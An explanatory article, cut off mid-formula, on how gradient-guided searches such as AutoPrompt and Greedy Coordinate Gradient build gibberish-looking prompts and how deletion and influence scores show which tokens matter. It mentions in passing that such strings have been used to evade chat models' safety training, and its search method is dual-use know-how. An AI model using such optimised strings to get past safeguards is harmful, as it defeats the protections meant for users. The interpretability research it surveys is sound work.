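# Machine-generated opaque prompts and how far their influential tokens can be read

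## What machine-generated prompts are and how they are found

A machine-generated prompt is input text that a search algorithm assembles to make a language model produce a chosen output. Many of these prompts look like gibberish but still work. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) wanted the model OPT-1.3b to name the continent a place is on. They found that putting the string "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" after the place's name gave more correct answers than the phrase "belongs to the continent of". This is odd because the model was trained on ordinary text, which is unlikely to have contained anything like that string.

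Such a string is usually called an *autoprompt*, after the algorithm that Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) presented in *AutoPrompt*. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, extended the word to machine-generated prompts in general. An autoprompt consists of tokens from the model's vocabulary, so anyone can type it in and look at it, unlike a "soft" or continuous prompt, which is a series of number vectors that need not correspond to any text. People have also used similar strings to get around the safety training of chat models, so how far a person can read them has some practical importance.

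### Tokens and next-token prediction

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and other symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of OPT-1.3b has 50,265 entries. Because many entries are fragments, a series of valid tokens can form a string like "communerug". Each token corresponds to an embedding, a fixed list of numbers (2,048 in OPT-1.3b) that the network uses in its calculations.

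Most current language models are decoder-only models. They process text from left to right and, at each point, output a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of these steps:

P(t₁, t₂, t₃ | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂)

A program generates text by picking a token, adding it to the end of the text so far and running the model again. If it always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, the same prompt yields the same continuation every time.

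Masked models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, instead fill a gap in a text and can use the words on both sides of it. Shin and colleagues developed AutoPrompt on these two models, but the method can also be applied to decoder-only models if the token to predict comes at the end.

### How the search works

There are too many possible prompts to try them all. OPT's vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²³ strings of only five tokens. A program also cannot simply improve a prompt through small adjustments, as it does when it trains a network, because a point halfway between the embeddings of two tokens is usually not the embedding of any token.

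AutoPrompt and similar methods avoid this problem with an idea from HotFlip, a 2018 method for finding small changes to a text that make a classifier misclassify it. The program uses calculus to estimate which swaps are likely to reduce a loss, then tests only those. The loss is usually −log P(target | prompt), which is small when the model gives the target output a high probability. The steps are as follows.

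1. Fix the number of tokens in the prompt and fill the slots with arbitrary starting tokens.
2. Run the model on the current prompt, then run the calculation backwards to get the gradient: how steeply the loss rises or falls as each number in a slot's embedding changes.
3. For every token *w* in the vocabulary, estimate what putting *w* in that slot would do to the loss: change ≈ (e_w − e_old) · gradient, where e_w is the embedding of *w* and e_old that of the token now in the slot.
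4. Take the *k* tokens with the most favourable estimates, put each into the slot in turn and run the model to get the true loss.
5. Keep the best prompt and repeat with another slot.

Shin and colleagues leave e_old out of their formula, which doesn't change the ranking because e_old contributes the same amount to every candidate's estimate. Step 3 saves a lot of computation. According to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), an exact answer would take a separate run of the model for every possible swap, while the estimate takes one backward pass.

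A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the vocabulary has three words with two-dimensional embeddings: *cup* at (1, 0), *moon* at (2, 1) and *night* at (1, 3). The prompt has one slot, which holds *cup*, and the target output is *night*. A simple formula can stand in for the network:

L(x, y) = 3.2 − 0.2x − 0.8y + 0.3y²

where (x, y) is the embedding in the slot. With *cup* the loss is 3.0, which means a probability of about 5% for the target. The gradient at *cup* is (−0.2, −0.8), and the two possible swaps come out like this:

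| Swap | e_w − e_old | Estimated change | Predicted loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *cup* → *moon* | (1, 1) | −1.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| *cup* → *night* | (0, 3) | −2.4 | 0.6 | 3.3 |

*Night* has by far the best estimate. In the test run, however, *night* raises the loss, while *moon* lowers it to 2.3, doubling the target's probability to about 10%. The search therefore replaces *cup* with *moon*. If it had tested only its top candidate (*k* = 1), it would have found no improvement and kept *cup*.

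The estimate goes wrong because a gradient describes the slope at one point, and *night* is more than twice as far from *cup* as *moon* is. *GlitchMiner* (2024) identifies this as a general weakness of the approach and the reason AutoPrompt and its successor, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, test large batches of candidates. Shin and colleagues used between 10 and 100 candidates per step in their experiments.

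Rakotonirina and colleagues built ten-token prompts with a variant of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches all slots at once. In each of up to 50 rounds, the program listed the 256 most promising replacements for every slot, drew 256 single swaps at random from these lists, tested them all and kept the one with the lowest loss.

Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the best prompt. Both are greedy, meaning they accept the best available swap at each step even if it rules out a better prompt later, and Shin and colleagues acknowledge that this sometimes makes theirs brittle. The result also depends on where the search begins, and Kervadec and colleagues obtained ten prompts for each of their tasks just by changing the random starting point. A given autoprompt is therefore one of many strings that would have worked, which is a reason for caution in interpreting any particular token.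 The prompt length is also fixed, so every slot ends up with a token even if the prompt doesn't need one there.

### Searching for a task template

The procedure works with any loss that a program can calculate from the model's output probabilities, and researchers have used it for three kinds of target. Shin and colleagues targeted a task, which was to test which facts BERT and RoBERTa had learned in training. They represented each kind of fact as a sentence with a gap. In "[X] is a [Y] by profession", [X] is a person and the model has to supply [Y]. A poor score with such a sentence may only mean that the wording was bad, so they let the search choose the wording.

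For each of 41 relations, such as profession or native language, the program searched for one template that raised the probability of the right answer across up to 1,000 known facts. Shin and colleagues barred proper nouns and any token that was a correct answer in the training data, so that the template could not contain the common answers. They then tested the templates on new facts. With seven tokens per template, BERT's top prediction was right 43.3% of the time, compared with 31.1% for templates written by people and 34.1% for the best single templates from an earlier project, which had mined Wikipedia and paraphrased the results.

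*Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues, 2023) compares some of these templates. The score is the percentage of facts for which the model's first choice is correct, and the scores for the manual templates come from BERT.

| Relation | Origin of template | Template | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | Manual | The native language of [X] is [Y] | 74.54 |
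| | Search on BERT | [X]PA communerug speaks proper [Y] | 84.87 |
| | Search on RoBERTa | [X]neau optionally fluent!?traditional [Y] | 81.61 |
| Profession | Manual | [X] is a [Y] by profession | 0.73 |
| | Search on BERT | [X] supporters studied politicians musician turned [Y] | 15.83 |
| | Search on RoBERTa | [X], astronomers businessman·former [Y] | 19.24 |
| Music played | Manual | [X] plays [Y] music | 0.7 |
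| | Search on BERT | [X] freaking genre orchestra fiction acid [Y] | 59.95 |
| | Search on RoBERTa | [X] blends postwar hostage drama sax [Y] | 52.97 |

The largest differences in score reflect the manual templates as much as the machine's. BERT must know something about what music people play, since another template gets the right answer 60% of the time. The plain sentence evidently failed to make clear what sort of word belonged in the blank. Shin and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the positions that athletes play, where the manual template scored 0.53. Manual templates do well when a short phrase makes clear what answer is wanted. On another test set, "[X] is the capital of [Y]" scored 73.93 and the searched template only 40.17.

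The templates are also less random than they look. The ones for profession mention politicians, a musician, astronomers and a businessman, and "musician turned" is a phrase that an English writer might well put before the name of a second career. The string that Kervadec and colleagues found for continents includes "Antarctica", which is one of the possible answers. Shin and colleagues warn that when one answer dominates the training data, the search often just makes that answer more likely whatever the subject, and this may explain some of the string's success. Still, searched templates had a broad advantage. Across 24 relations, Kervadec and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 46.1% for them on OPT-1.3b, against 28.8% for templates written by people.

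All of these results come from models that are older and much smaller than those in use today. The versions of BERT and RoBERTa that Shin and colleagues tested have 110 million and 355 million parameters. Models have since become far better at following plain instructions, which is why Rakotonirina and colleagues call the original purpose of autoprompts "somewhat obsolete". People still use machines to search for good task prompts, but much of this work now uses ordinary language. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) had a language model criticise a prompt in words and then edit it to address the criticism. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) likewise had one model write and rewrite fluent instructions for another, without using gradients.

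### Searching for one exact continuation

The target of a search can also be a single piece of text. The loss is then −log P(continuation | prompt), and the search succeeds when the model, given the autoprompt, generates exactly that continuation. Rakotonirina and colleagues used this kind of target. They took English passages from Wikipedia, had the model continue each by greedy decoding for up to 25 tokens, and searched for a ten-token autoprompt that led to the same continuation.

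A model sometimes recites a passage from its training data, and a prompt that triggers recitation may work differently from one that leads to new text. To exclude recitations, the researchers compared the model's continuation with the article's actual next words using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap in word sequences, and dropped every passage that scored above 0.1. They also discarded searches that failed to reproduce the model's continuation exactly. For their main model, Pythia-6.9B, this left 208 sets, each with an original passage, an autoprompt and the continuation both produce. The passages average 39 tokens and the continuations about eight. In one set, the autoprompt includes "Ryan", "184" and "critics" and ends with an opening quotation mark, and the model then writes that the film is a mess worth seeing.

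This loss does not reward ordinary language, and *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gibberish to that omission. The loss depends on how probable the answer is given the prompt, but not on how probable the prompt itself is as text, so a fluent question and a jumble score equally well if they make the answer equally likely. Some researchers add a fluency penalty to correct for this.

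### Searching for an evil twin

Two prompts may share their most probable continuation but differ in every other output the model might produce. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) therefore set the harder goal of finding an autoprompt that reproduces the whole distribution of outputs that a given natural prompt leads to. They call it an evil twin, a twin because it has the same effect on the model and evil because people cannot understand it.

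Their yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Write *q* for the natural prompt, *p* for the candidate twin and *d* for an output. Then

KL(q ‖ p) = the average of [log P(d | q) − log P(d | p)] over outputs *d* that the model produces from *q*

It is zero when the two prompts give every output the same probability, and otherwise it is positive. No one can average over all possible outputs, so Melamed and colleagues draw a sample d₁, …, dₙ from the natural prompt and use

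estimated KL = (1/n) Σ log P(dᵢ | q) − (1/n) Σ log P(dᵢ | p)

The first sum depends only on the natural prompt and the sample, so it is the same for every candidate prompt. The estimate gets smaller only when the second sum, the log-probability of the sampled outputs under *p*, gets larger. Minimising the estimated KL divergence therefore means finding the prompt under which the sampled outputs are most likely, which is called maximum likelihood.

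Suppose a natural prompt has two possible outputs, A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and a sample of ten contains eight As and two Bs. If a candidate prompt gives A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the sample's average log-probability is −0.526 and the KL divergence is 0.026. If another candidate gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the figures are −1.332 and 0.832. The two candidates differ by 0.806 on both measures, so ranking them by likelihood gives the same order as ranking them by KL divergence.

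In their main experiment, Melamed and colleagues took 100 instructions from a public collection, sampled 100 outputs for each from the chat model Vicuna-7B, and ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient on the outputs to search for a prompt. For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the same outputs and asked it to guess a prompt that could have produced them. One instruction was "Describe the star formation process." GPT-4 proposed a sensible question, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", with a KL divergence of 16.3 from the original. The search produced "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4.

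With natural logarithms, a divergence of 4.4 means that a typical output of the original instruction is about 80 times less likely after the garbled prompt than after the instruction itself. After GPT-4's question, it is about 12 million times less likely. These factors accumulate token by token over a whole answer, so small differences in wording or layout can produce them. The figures show only that the garbled prompt gets answers closer to those of the original instruction than GPT-4's question does. Rakotonirina and colleagues make a broader claim, that the garbled prompt is more likely than the question to get information about star formation out of the model. But GPT-4's question may well lead to good accounts of star formation in other words.

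The comparison also favors the gibberish prompts more than it seems to. GPT-4 guessed its prompt, while the search repeatedly adjusted its own to do well on the measure used to compare them. In every case, the original instruction is itself a fully readable prompt with a divergence of zero.

When the search began from arbitrary tokens, its prompts came closer to the original than GPT-4's guesses in only 54% of cases. When it began from GPT-4's guess, the figure rose to 92%. This makes an evil twin harder to interpret, because some of its legible words may be left over from the guess. Another instruction in the set asked for associations with the word *eternity*, which it did not put in quotation marks. GPT-4's version put the word in single quotation marks, and so does the garbled twin, which very probably took them from the guess. Many of the twins also worked on models other than Vicuna,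 so their effect does not always depend on features unique to that model.

### Influence, readability and explanation

A reader of the template "supporters studied politicians musician turned" may conclude that BERT answers with a profession because the template mentions politicians and musicians. That conclusion rests on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

It assumes that "musician" influences the output. An experimenter can check this without understanding the prompt, by deleting or replacing the token and comparing the model's outputs before and after. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) use deletion to compute an influence score, which is the KL divergence between the model's outputs for the full prompt and for the prompt without the token. A high score shows that the token affects the output, but not why.

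It also assumes that a person can read the token, that is, know what it means or recognize it as important. Only people can supply evidence for this. Ishibashi and colleagues note that such prompts are supposed to be interpretable because they are made of ordinary vocabulary, but that it is often hard to tell which tokens matter for the task. They give "neau" as an example. A prompt may depend on a meaningless fragment while a familiar word in it has no effect.

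Finally, it assumes that the reader's explanation is correct. "Musician" could be both legible and influential while the explanation is false, for instance if the token matters because of its position rather than its meaning. A faithful explanation reflects what actually produced the output, and it should still hold when someone changes the prompt. If "musician" matters because of its meaning, then replacing it with "surgeon" should also make BERT output professions, and replacing it with a word of the same length that is unrelated to work should not.

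## What happens when tokens are deleted, and why the last one matters most

The simplest way to find out whether a token influences the output is to delete it and run the model again. Researchers have done this with autoprompts in two ways. In pruning, a program keeps deleting tokens as long as the continuation stays the same. In influence scoring, the program deletes one token, measures how much the output probabilities change, and puts the token back before testing the next. With both methods, the last token of the prompt usually turns out to matter most, partly because of how decoder-only models work and partly because of the deletion test itself.

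### The prompts in the central study

The main pruning results come from Rakotonirina and colleagues, who used six models from the Pythia and OLMo families because both have public training data. They started with 25,000 random English passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each passage was 35 to 80 words long and contained no sentence boundary, so the model usually had to continue an unfinished sentence. It stopped at the first sentence-ending punctuation mark. The researchers dropped passages that looked memorised and those with continuations of fewer than four tokens, which left about 5,000 targets for the search.

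The researchers settled on ten-token autoprompts by trial. Shorter ones usually failed to produce the target, and longer ones only added tokens that did nothing. Because the search ended after 50 rounds and only exact matches counted, 208 sets remained for Pythia-6.9B. The other collections range from 104 sets for OLMo-7B-Instruct, a version of OLMo-7B trained to follow instructions, to 2,473 for Pythia-1.4B, where the search took about 600 hours of GPU time. The researchers kept the collections for larger models small because the search is slow. They do not report how many searches they started for each model, so the collection sizes don't show how often a search succeeds.

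Keeping only exact matches limits what the results apply to. The data can't include a continuation that takes fifteen carefully chosen tokens to produce, or one that the search would have reached in round 60. The remaining targets are probably the easier ones. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed and colleagues cite a finding by Cherepanova and Zou that searches succeed more easily when the target is short and comes from a familiar kind of text, such as Wikipedia. The targets here come from Wikipedia-style text and average about eight tokens. If easy targets also need fewer tokens, these autoprompts may contain more unnecessary tokens than autoprompts for harder targets would.

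### Pruning a prompt until the output changes

The pruning procedure works as follows.

1. Delete each token in turn, which gives ten prompts of nine tokens, and run the model on each.
2. Keep a shortened prompt that still produces the original continuation. If several do, pick one at random.
3. Repeat with the shortened prompt.
4. Stop when every further deletion changes the continuation, or when only one token is left.

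This takes at most 54 runs of the model per autoprompt, while testing every possible combination of deletions would take about a thousand. On Pythia-6.9B, Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten 73.2% of the autoprompts, and those lost an average of 2.6 of their ten tokens. Across all autoprompts, the average loss was about 1.9 tokens.

For example, one autoprompt makes the model write that a film is a mess worth seeing. The program could delete "proper", "SP", "184" and a fragment beginning with "Mat", but it had to keep "pulls", "Ryan", "critics", "embry" and the opening quotation mark that ends the prompt. Anyone who tried to explain how "184" helped produce the output would have been explaining a token that wasn't needed.

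Some of the gibberish is therefore left over from a search that had to fill ten slots. The deleted tokens support this, because across the data set 46.6% of them were what the researchers call non-linguistic (digits, punctuation, code fragments and unusual characters), compared with 24.1% of the tokens that stayed. Pruning still does not make the prompts readable. The non-linguistic tokens that remain are not parts of words, and the pruned film prompt is about as strange as the original.

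The last of the ten tokens was almost never deleted, and the tokens just before it were also harder to remove than earlier ones.

The results for the other models vary a good deal. The averages in this table include prompts that lost no tokens, and the last column gives the results of the same procedure on the original Wikipedia passages.

| Model | Autoprompts tested | Share that could be shortened | Tokens deleted per autoprompt (of 10) | Tokens deleted per natural passage |
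|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,473 | 60% | 1.2 | 21.9 of 38.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 208 | 73% | about 1.9 | 23.8 of 39.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 129 | 86% | 2.9 | 23.8 of 37.5 |
| OLMo-1B | 500 | 60% | 1.2 | 23.4 of 38.4 |
| OLMo-7B | 115 | 60% | 1.2 | 24.0 of 38.9 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 104 | 27% | 0.4 | 21.4 of 39.8 |

In the Pythia family, larger models have more prunable autoprompts, but OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B show no difference. These results don't establish an effect of model size, because each model has its own set of successful searches, and Pythia-12B's set is a twentieth the size of Pythia-1.4B's. The differences between models may partly reflect which targets each search reached.

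OLMo-7B-Instruct is the exception, since only about a quarter of its autoprompts could lose even one token. It tolerated deletions much better in natural passages, which lost more than half their tokens, nearly as large a share as with the other models. Perhaps an instruction-tuned model is harder to steer, so the search needs nearly every token, but the researchers did not test this. The OLMo result does show that the "roughly 20%" reported for Pythia-6.9B is not a general property of autoprompts.

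### Natural prompts can lose even more

The last column of the table is the study's control. With Pythia-6.9B, the program could delete tokens from more than 99.5% of the natural passages, and on average it could delete 61% of the passage. In 95% of the passages, some of the deleted tokens were among the last ten, so the result is not only due to the beginning of a long passage having little effect on its end. One passage ended with "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third". Deleting "the Government for" ruins the grammar, but the model still continued with "of which would come from the Treasury".

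The last token was again the hardest to remove, even more so than in autoprompts. Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that autoprompts exploit the way models process any text. They suggest that models may rely on a simplified version of language in which many words have no specific role.

The control does show that natural text, like gibberish, contains tokens that make no difference to the model's output. The percentages are harder to compare. After pruning, a natural passage still had about 15 tokens on average, while an autoprompt had about eight. The autoprompt was shorter to begin with because the search had to fit everything into ten slots, whereas the Wikipedia writers were not trying to save tokens. The researchers also stopped the model after a few words, and a detail that made no difference to the rest of the sentence might well have mattered two sentences later.

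### Scoring the influence of each token

Pruning gives only a yes or no for each deletion. Suppose a prompt gives continuation A a probability of 90% and continuation B 10%, and deleting one token changes these to 60% and 40%. Greedy decoding produces A both times, so the token counts as prunable, although the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.23.

The influence score registers such changes. For token *i* in prompt *p*, it is

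sᵢ = KL(p ‖ p₋ᵢ)

where p₋ᵢ is the prompt without that token. A program estimates it from a sample of the full prompt's outputs, just as it does in the search for an evil twin.

Melamed and colleagues calculated these scores for evil twins on 17 open models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. Nine are base models, which have only learned to continue text, and eight are instruction-tuned versions. They also trained a small model on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic stories simple enough for a three-year-old. The model's vocabulary consists of whole words, so its autoprompts contain no fragments like "embry" and a person can judge each word directly.

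This data set is also selective, because the researchers discarded every twin with a KL divergence above 10 from its natural prompt. That left 2,043 of 5,000 twins for the word-level model and between 532 and 1,156 of 1,200 for each open model. But this cutoff is looser than requiring an exact match, and the sampled outputs reflect more of the model's behaviour than a single continuation does.

When the researchers ranked the tokens of each prompt by score, the top token scored far higher than the others, and tokens further down the ranking had very little influence. Natural prompts showed the same pattern. The table gives two of the published pairs. The natural prompt for the word-level model is "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." The matching machine-generated prompt begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles" and ends "waved glanced dancers."

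| Model | Prompt | Highest score | Next | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level model | Natural | final full stop, 14.80 | "Tom", 7.65 | "played", 2.13 |
| Word-level model | Evil twin | final full stop, 16.23 | "Bee", 2.75 | "dancers", 0.74 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Natural | final full stop, 4.00 | "Construct", 2.04 | "book", 1.74 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Evil twin | final "?).", 3.68 | "URL", 2.65 | ":**", 0.77 |

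The scores are logarithmic, so the differences are larger than they look. With natural logarithms, a score of 16.23 means that deleting the full stop makes a typical output of the evil twin about 11 million times less likely. Deleting "Bee" makes it about 16 times less likely, and deleting "dancers" about 2 times. For the full stop of the natural prompt, the factor is about 2.7 million. In the Pythia twin, however, the gap between the punctuation and "URL" is much smaller, so how much one token dominates depends on the prompt and the model.

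The evil twin for the word-level model also contains the name "Tom", in the middle of the string. "Tom" has the second-highest score in the natural prompt, but it is not among the top three in the evil twin, where deleting it changes the output less than deleting "dancers" does. A reader who knows the natural prompt would probably still pick out "Tom" as the token that matters. A token can evidently be readable and relevant to the subject without having much influence in its position.

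An earlier experiment seems to conflict with these results. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and colleagues replaced tokens with a placeholder for unknown text instead of deleting them. This generally did more damage to evil twins than to natural prompts, and in several models nearly every token of a twin had some effect. They had expected a few tokens to matter and many to make no difference. The two results are compatible because a token can have some effect and still have far less than the most influential one. The experiment also covered only the first six positions, so it left out the last token in longer prompts.

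### Why the last position is special

In a decoder-only model, every position in the text has a state, a list of numbers that starts out as the embedding of the token there. Each layer of the network adds two updates to it. The attention update brings in information from the same position and earlier ones, and the feed-forward update transforms the position's own state. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the final state at the last position *t* of a model with *L* layers is

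h_t = e_t + (attention₁ + feed-forward₁) + … + (attention_L + feed-forward_L)

where e_t is the embedding of the last token. The model calculates the probabilities for the next token from this state alone. An earlier token can affect them only if attention carries information about it to the last position, possibly through positions in between. The last token doesn't depend on this, because its own embedding is the starting point of the sum.

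Both research teams attribute the last token's influence to this left-to-right design. The argument applies only to the first token the model generates. When the model generates the second, the first generated token is in the last position, and the prompt ends one position earlier. But the first generated token usually determines how the rest goes, and a continuation that starts differently can't match the original exactly.

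The argument also applies to the final position itself, whatever token is there. Deleting the last token makes the one before it the new last token. In the twin about Bee and the dancers, the model then has to predict what follows "dancers", a word the search did not choose for the end of a prompt. Deleting a token from the middle leaves the final token in place, so the two deletions are not equivalent, even though the same formula scores both.

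### Deleting the last token also shifts the output

The way in which both methods compare outputs adds to the effect. Take "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass" without its full stop. The model will very probably generate a full stop first. From then on, the text is identical to the original prompt, and so are the probabilities of everything that can follow. In symbols, if *x* is the deleted last token and *d* any output, then

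P(x, d | p without x) = P(x | p without x) × P(d | p)

The model may therefore tell exactly the same story, only one token later. The influence score does not adjust for this delay, because it measures how likely the original outputs are immediately after the shortened prompt, where a new sentence would have to start without a full stop before it. If the model gives the first word of that sentence a probability of one in a million, that word alone adds 13.8 to the score, which could account for most of the 14.80 in the example.

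Pruning has the same weakness. If the program deletes the opening quotation mark from the film prompt and the model supplies one itself, the continuation starts with an extra token and counts as changed. This may be one reason the last token of a natural passage is so hard to remove. In ordinary text, each word helps predict the next, so the model will often put the last word back when it is deleted.

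Final punctuation may score high only because it separates the prompt from the output, so a high score does not show that it determines what the text is about. A fairer test would let the model generate one extra token and then compare what follows, but neither team reports having done that. Deleting "Bee" or "URL" avoids this problem because the output still starts after the same final token. Their scores, though smaller, may be better evidence of where the content comes from.

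### What a chat template changes

People mostly use instruction-tuned models through a chat interface, which wraps each message in a template. The template adds a marker before the message to open the user's turn, and markers after it to close that turn and open the model's reply. The last token of the user's prompt is therefore no longer the last token before the model's answer.

If the explanations above are right, the last token of the prompt should lose much of its advantage in this setting. Its embedding is no longer the starting point for the prediction, and a missing full stop no longer shifts the output, because the reply begins after the template with or without it. The template stays the same when the prompt changes, so information about the request has to reach the final position through attention.

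It is unclear whether the published results test this. Melamed and colleagues note in an appendix to the original evil-twins paper that the template was present while they optimised prompts for Vicuna, although they left it out of the printed examples. The search could not change the template. Their 2025 paper builds on the same framework but does not specify whether the influence scores for instruction-tuned models come from prompts inside a template. Rakotonirina and colleagues do not mention a template for OLMo-7B-Instruct. They built its data as they did for the base models, by having the model continue unfinished Wikipedia sentences, which suggests that they used plain text.

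Melamed and colleagues write in general terms that punctuation is the most common kind of top-ranked token, but their breakdown by model shows this only for base models. In the instruction-tuned models, nouns are the most common. This would be expected if a template stood between the prompt's final punctuation and the output, but it could also be an effect of instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to the content of a request instead of continuing its text. Scoring the same prompts on the same model with and without the template would separate the two explanations. Until someone does this, the evidence for a dominant last token is strongest for base models that continue plain text, and all four prompts in the table of scores come from such models.

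### Deletion in models that fill a gap

Masked models are a useful comparison because they make their prediction at a gap, which need not be at the end of the input. Ishibashi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The input was the first sentence, the gap, ten tokens found by AutoPrompt and the second sentence, in that order. The last AutoPrompt token was therefore in the middle of the input, further from the gap than the other nine.

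On a data set called CommitmentBank, four such autoprompts had an average accuracy of 68.3%. When the researchers deleted one token at a time, accuracy fell to between 59.4% and 65.6%, depending on the position. Deleting the fourth token lowered it the most. Accuracy was 62.9% without the tenth and last token, about the same as the 62.1% without the first. A second data set, MNLI, adds little, because the autoprompts scored only 37.7% there before any deletion, not far above the one-third expected from random guessing.

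When the researchers deleted seven of the ten tokens, accuracy on CommitmentBank fell to 57.6% if they started from the front and to 51.3% if they started from the back. The later tokens may have mattered somewhat more as a group, but none of them mattered nearly as much as the last token does in decoder-only models. Ishibashi and colleagues call the prompts "highly sensitive" to deletion in their abstract and "relatively robust" to it in their conclusion. Both descriptions are defensible, since deleting one token lowered accuracy by three to nine percentage points and deleting seven lowered it by 11 to 17.

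The comparison is consistent with the architectural explanation but doesn't prove it, because the architecture isn't the only difference. Accuracy is also a less sensitive measure than the exact-match test in the central study. A deletion can change the probabilities a great deal without changing which of three answers the model chooses, while a single different word is enough to fail the exact-match test.

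The search procedure also affects how influence is distributed across tokens. Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?*, used five-token AutoPrompt templates to retrieve facts from 15 models of several types. They also tried a search in which one model proposes candidate tokens and another chooses among them. The prompts that worked best across models came from pairing BERT with T5. These prompts had information spread more evenly over their tokens, and deleting tokens harmed their performance less. A search that uses two models may be less able to rely on a single token that works well for only one of them. Neither BERT nor T5 is a decoder-only model, so it is unclear whether the same method would make a prompt for Pythia less dependent on its last token.

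### What deletion can miss

A token with a low influence score can still be relevant, since another token may have the same effect. Suppose a prompt contains both "film" and "movie", and either is enough to make the model write a review. In the invented figures below, the output is either a review or something else.

| Deleted | Probability of a review | KL divergence from the full prompt |
|---|---|---|
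| Nothing | 0.90 | 0 |
| "film" | 0.88 | 0.002 |
| "movie" | 0.88 | 0.002 |
| Both | 0.05 | 2.38 |

Judged by their individual scores, neither "film" nor "movie" matters, although together they account for almost the whole effect. Greedy pruning does a little better, because after deleting one of the words it has to keep the other. But if it happens to delete "film", then "film" counts as superfluous and "movie" as necessary, and a different random choice would reverse the labels. Whether a token can be pruned thus depends on what the program has already deleted. Repeating the procedure with different random choices would show which tokens can stand in for each other.

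Adding influence scores can also overstate the tokens' combined effect. If the model needs both "New" and "York", deleting either one does as much damage as deleting both, so each word gets the full score and their sum counts the same effect twice. Influence scores are therefore not shares of a total, and a score of 4 does not mean that a token contributes twice as much as one with a score of 2.

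Greedy pruning can also stop too early. For example, a prompt might contain a pair of brackets that could be deleted together without changing the output, while deleting only one would change it. The program tests one deletion at a time, so it keeps both. The share of tokens removed in the central study is therefore a minimum for the share that could be removed.

Deleting a token also brings together the tokens on either side of it, which may join two fragments into a new word or separate a fragment from the word it belonged to. The damage then comes partly from this new pairing. This matters especially for autoprompts, because they contain many fragments and their token order affects the result.

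Some researchers replace tokens instead of deleting them, which avoids leaving a gap in the prompt. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes replacing a token with its nearest neighbours, the tokens with the most similar embeddings. The method generates several outputs for each version of the prompt and measures how similar they are in meaning to outputs from the original. A model that samples its words rarely gives the same answer twice, so the method treats the token as important if the new outputs differ from the original ones more than the original ones differ from one another.

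The method needs only the model's text outputs, so it works on commercial models whose probabilities are hidden. An extra full stop is also less likely to distort the results, because the method compares meanings. It treats "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" as nearly the same answer, whereas an exact-match test would treat them as different.

However, the method measures the effect of replacing a token with a similar one, which can differ from the effect of deleting it. If the program replaces "film" with "movie", the output will probably stay the same, and "film" will seem unimportant even if the prompt would fail without any such word. The method also changes one token at a time, so, like deletion, it can miss the influence of redundant tokens. Rauba and colleagues demonstrate it on ordinary prompts, such as requests for legal advice,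 where an unexpected sensitivity to a person's name may reveal a problem. Applying it to autoprompts would be harder, because it is not obvious what would count as a small change to a fragment like "embry".

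## What text statistics show about the last token and the rest

Deleting the last token of an autoprompt usually changes the output, but that would also happen if the token were a meaningless fragment. Corpus counts can show whether the output often follows that token in ordinary text. Rakotonirina and colleagues looked up pairs of neighbouring tokens in the Pile, the 800-gigabyte text collection used to train Pythia.

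### Natural pairs at the boundary

The researchers compared token pairs inside the original Wikipedia passages, inside the autoprompts, and at the boundary, where the last token of the autoprompt meets the first token of the continuation. Most pairs inside the autoprompts never occur in the Pile, but the boundary pairs are about as frequent as pairs in the Wikipedia passages.

Some of the published examples show these links. The right-hand column lists earlier words in the autoprompt that seem related to the continuation.

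| Last token | Continuation | Related words earlier in the autoprompt |
|---|---|---|
| decides | to sell it to pay off her debts. | "painting", "creditors" |
| coincide | with the Garden State Parkway. | "Broadway", "Gardens" |
| technical | skills to protect herself and others. | "protective", "talents" |
| energy | is transferred to the surrounding water. | "transferring", "splash" |
| metropolitan | area was still in its infancy. | "earliest", "Jacksonville" |

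The comparison uses raw frequencies, which may exaggerate the contrast. Many continuations start with a very common word such as "the", "to" or "with", which can follow almost anything. A boundary pair therefore has a fair chance of occurring in the Pile even if the last token is arbitrary, while a pair inside an autoprompt may consist of two rare tokens. Pairing the first token of each continuation with another token from the same autoprompt would be a useful control, but the researchers do not report one. "Coincide with" and "metropolitan area" are clearly more than chance combinations, but it is hard to say how much of the overall result comes from common words.

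### Why the search favours such pairs

The pattern is what one would expect from the loss. For a continuation t₁, …, tₘ and a prompt *p*, the search minimises

−log P(t₁ | p) − log P(t₂ | p, t₁) − … − log P(tₘ | p, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

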